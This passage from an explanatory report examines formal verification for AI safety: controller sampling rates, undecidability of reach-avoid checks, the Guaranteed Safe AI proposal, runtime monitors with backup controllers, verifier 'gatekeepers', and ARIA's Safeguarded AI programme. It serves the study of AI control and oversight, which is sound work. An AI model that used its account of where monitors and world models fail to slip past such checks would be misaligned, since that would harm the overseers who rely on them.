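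| How often the robot updates its speed | Distance after 0.5 s | Within 0.6 m? |
|---|---|---|
| Every 0.05 s | 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599 m | yes |
| Every 0.01 s | 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605 m | no |
| Continuously | e^(−0.5) = 0.607 m | no |

With slower updates, the robot keeps a speed it chose when it was further away, so it moves slightly faster. Something similar probably happens in the pendulum.

Both pendulum verdicts are correct for their own models. The benchmark describes the sampled controller, so the correct verdict for it is "verified". If an engineer later installs a faster computer that updates every 0.01 seconds, the proof no longer applies, even though the change looks like an improvement. In the simpler system, the same change would break the specification.

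### What no algorithm can decide

Some limits would remain even with perfect models. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case, partly because plans can be extremely long. With 20 facts that are each true or false, the shortest plan may need more than a million steps. Motion planning for robots with many joints is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as difficult.

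No algorithm can decide every reach-avoid question over unlimited time, even for the simplest possible motion. Schilling and colleagues considered this case, in which the robot's velocity depends only on the action the tree has picked. The robot's position can represent a computer's memory, and the tree's actions can change it one step at a time, so the robot can imitate any program. Deciding whether the robot ever reaches an area can then require deciding whether a program ever stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do for every program. Reach-avoid questions are also undecidable in general for hybrid automata, models that switch between different equations of motion, even if every equation is linear.

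A time limit makes the question decidable for the simple robot, though still PSPACE-complete. But a check over 10 seconds won't find a violation at 11 seconds.

With more complicated equations, verifiers also need a tolerance. A computer with finite precision may be unable to settle whether the robot's closest distance to the closed area is exactly zero, but it can always establish at least one of two overlapping claims, such as that the distance is above zero or that it is below a millimetre. If time and all the variables have limits, there are algorithms that always return either "safe" or "unsafe if some numbers in the model change by up to the tolerance". They never call an unsafe system safe, but they may return the second answer for a safe system whose margin is smaller than the tolerance. Few engineers would want to build a system with so little margin.

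Undecidability also applies to a class of systems as a whole, so individual systems in that class may still be verifiable. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems to be verifiable. This seems right, and researchers do this when they train controllers to produce small enclosures.

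### Guaranteed Safe AI

More careful verification can close the gaps between checks and match the model to the real controller, but it can't add a harm that nobody listed or correct a false assumption about the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) address these two problems as part of a general proposal that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. They argue that tests alone can't provide one. The guarantee depends on three components, and the table shows what each would be for the parking robot.

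| Component | Parking robot | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world | The graph of states and moves | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that someone has proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws |
| Safety specification, which describes acceptable effects | ¬u U g | The opinions of human judges | A formal definition of everything people want |
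| Verifier, which checks the AI against the other two | A model checker | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

Beyond robots, the proposal's examples include self-driving cars, medical advice, data centre management and machines that synthesise DNA. The paper uses "safety" in the everyday sense, which is broader than Alpern and Schneider's definition.

People are hard to model accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model include a range of possible behaviours for each person and the verifier check all of them. Pek and Althoff's method for cars already does this by enclosing every legal motion of the other road users.

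### Harms that nobody listed

The specification ¬u U g covers only the closed area. If someone spills oil in the corridor, the detour still passes every check in this report so far, because the model doesn't represent oil.

Designers often have to use a proxy for the harm they care about. Suppose chemicals have leaked onto a floor, and the designer marks a rectangle over the puddle as unsafe, but the puddle extends 0.3 m beyond one side. A robot wandering at random would seldom touch that strip, but one whose planner looks for the shortest route will drive along the edge of the rectangle, and so through the puddle, on every trip that passes that side.

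This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the AI is good at planning. A margin around the rectangle would help here, but only because the designer knows which harm to guard against.

The harm can also happen somewhere the model doesn't include. One participant in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* asks how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Each message the program sends might be ordinary. The participant argues that it is realistic to aim to prove that the program itself behaves as intended, but that proving it harms nothing else would require describing everything else.

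A designer could forbid the program to send any messages, but the program would then be safe and mostly useless, like the robot that never leaves s0.

### When the world differs from the model

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. For example, reading one row of a memory chip rapidly and repeatedly can change bits in neighbouring rows. A proof about the software assumes that memory keeps its contents, so it can't rule out this kind of attack.

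The paper gives a simple formula for the effect of such errors. Suppose a policy is provably safe for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then in the real world the policy is safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A robot that makes a decision every 0.2 seconds takes 18,000 steps an hour, so a 99% guarantee for one hour requires an error probability below about one in 1.8 million at each step. The true chance of a safe run may be higher than the guarantee, because a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to harm.

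Engineers could try to establish that figure by testing. For 95% confidence, they would need about 5.4 million steps, or 300 hours of operation, without a wrong prediction. That is feasible, but the result holds only if the steps are independent and conditions stay the same. The AI itself may change those conditions. In the paper's example, people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

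Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong. If the monitor finds one, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state, since switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. This keeps n small in the formula above, although the risk still adds up over many periods.

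Monitoring works best when the first sign of an error comes before the harm. A car can detect that another driver is speeding and brake. Monitoring is much less useful when a DNA sequence turns out to be dangerous after someone has made it.

### Can anyone build the world model?

The most common objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that nobody can model open environments well enough. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the present state of the world, and Dickson doubts that anyone could collect enough.

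Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that to prove a DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would need to know what it does in the body. Biologists don't yet know what much of human DNA and RNA does. Hatfield-Dodds compares asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection. One of their replies is that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This is an honest approach, but it doesn't make the guarantee useful. If the model is uncertain enough about biology, the verifier will reject every new sequence or give a bound that nobody would accept.

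They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires an accurate model of the world. If such an AI is possible, then so is the model. But the AI's model might be a neural network that nobody understands, and the proposal needs one that people can trust. The paper itself expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

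Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Other people can then dispute the assumptions, and a monitor can check some of them. But the assumptions may still be false, or there may be too many for anyone to review.

Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, replies to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena. Another participant objects that the basic laws are not enough, because to get from quantum physics to the freezing of water, scientists choose approximations for that particular problem, guided by experiments. This objection seems stronger, because a verifier needs a model it can compute with. It also couldn't work out from the laws of physics alone whether a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van.

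In a debate about Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, a sceptic argues that the world model would have to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it checks. If it couldn't distinguish harmless code from an attack that uses an unknown flaw, for instance, it would have to block all code. A defender replies that the model only has to predict what matters to the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure without modelling its users.

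The sceptic accepts these examples but points out ordinary tools can already handle them. So the proposal adds something only if some important questions need a better world model than engineers have now, but a much narrower one than a general AI has. The defender's example is whether a new drug is harmful to ingest, which would need a detailed model of the human body. Nobody has built such a model, so the question remains open.

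### Where the work stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to build support for "gatekeepers" by showing that AI could manage systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. A gatekeeper would let an AI's output through only after a verifier had approved it.

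The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to pay for specialised ones that could use the programme's tools. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the new director, Ammann, moves the £18 million intended for that work to the tools themselves. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

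ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, although existing projects can finish. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify critical software and others to attack it.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the world model is much less of a problem there. A program's immediate surroundings are other programs, which engineers can describe exactly. Verified software has also already withstood long and determined attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter, in an earlier American military programme. But success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that anyone can model a city street or a human body. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a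 model is consistent rather than correct.

Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme and has since turned to a different approach to AI safety. *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, presents this as a move away from formal verification. The proposal has therefore lost its most prominent advocate, but that isn't evidence against the method.

The verifier is probably the easiest of the three components to improve. In the reply to Dickson, Omohundro wrote that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to read. The programme is therefore funding tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases. It also seeks ways to show outsiders that a proof applies to the system in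 front of them and not to a slightly different one, such as a pendulum controller with another update rate.
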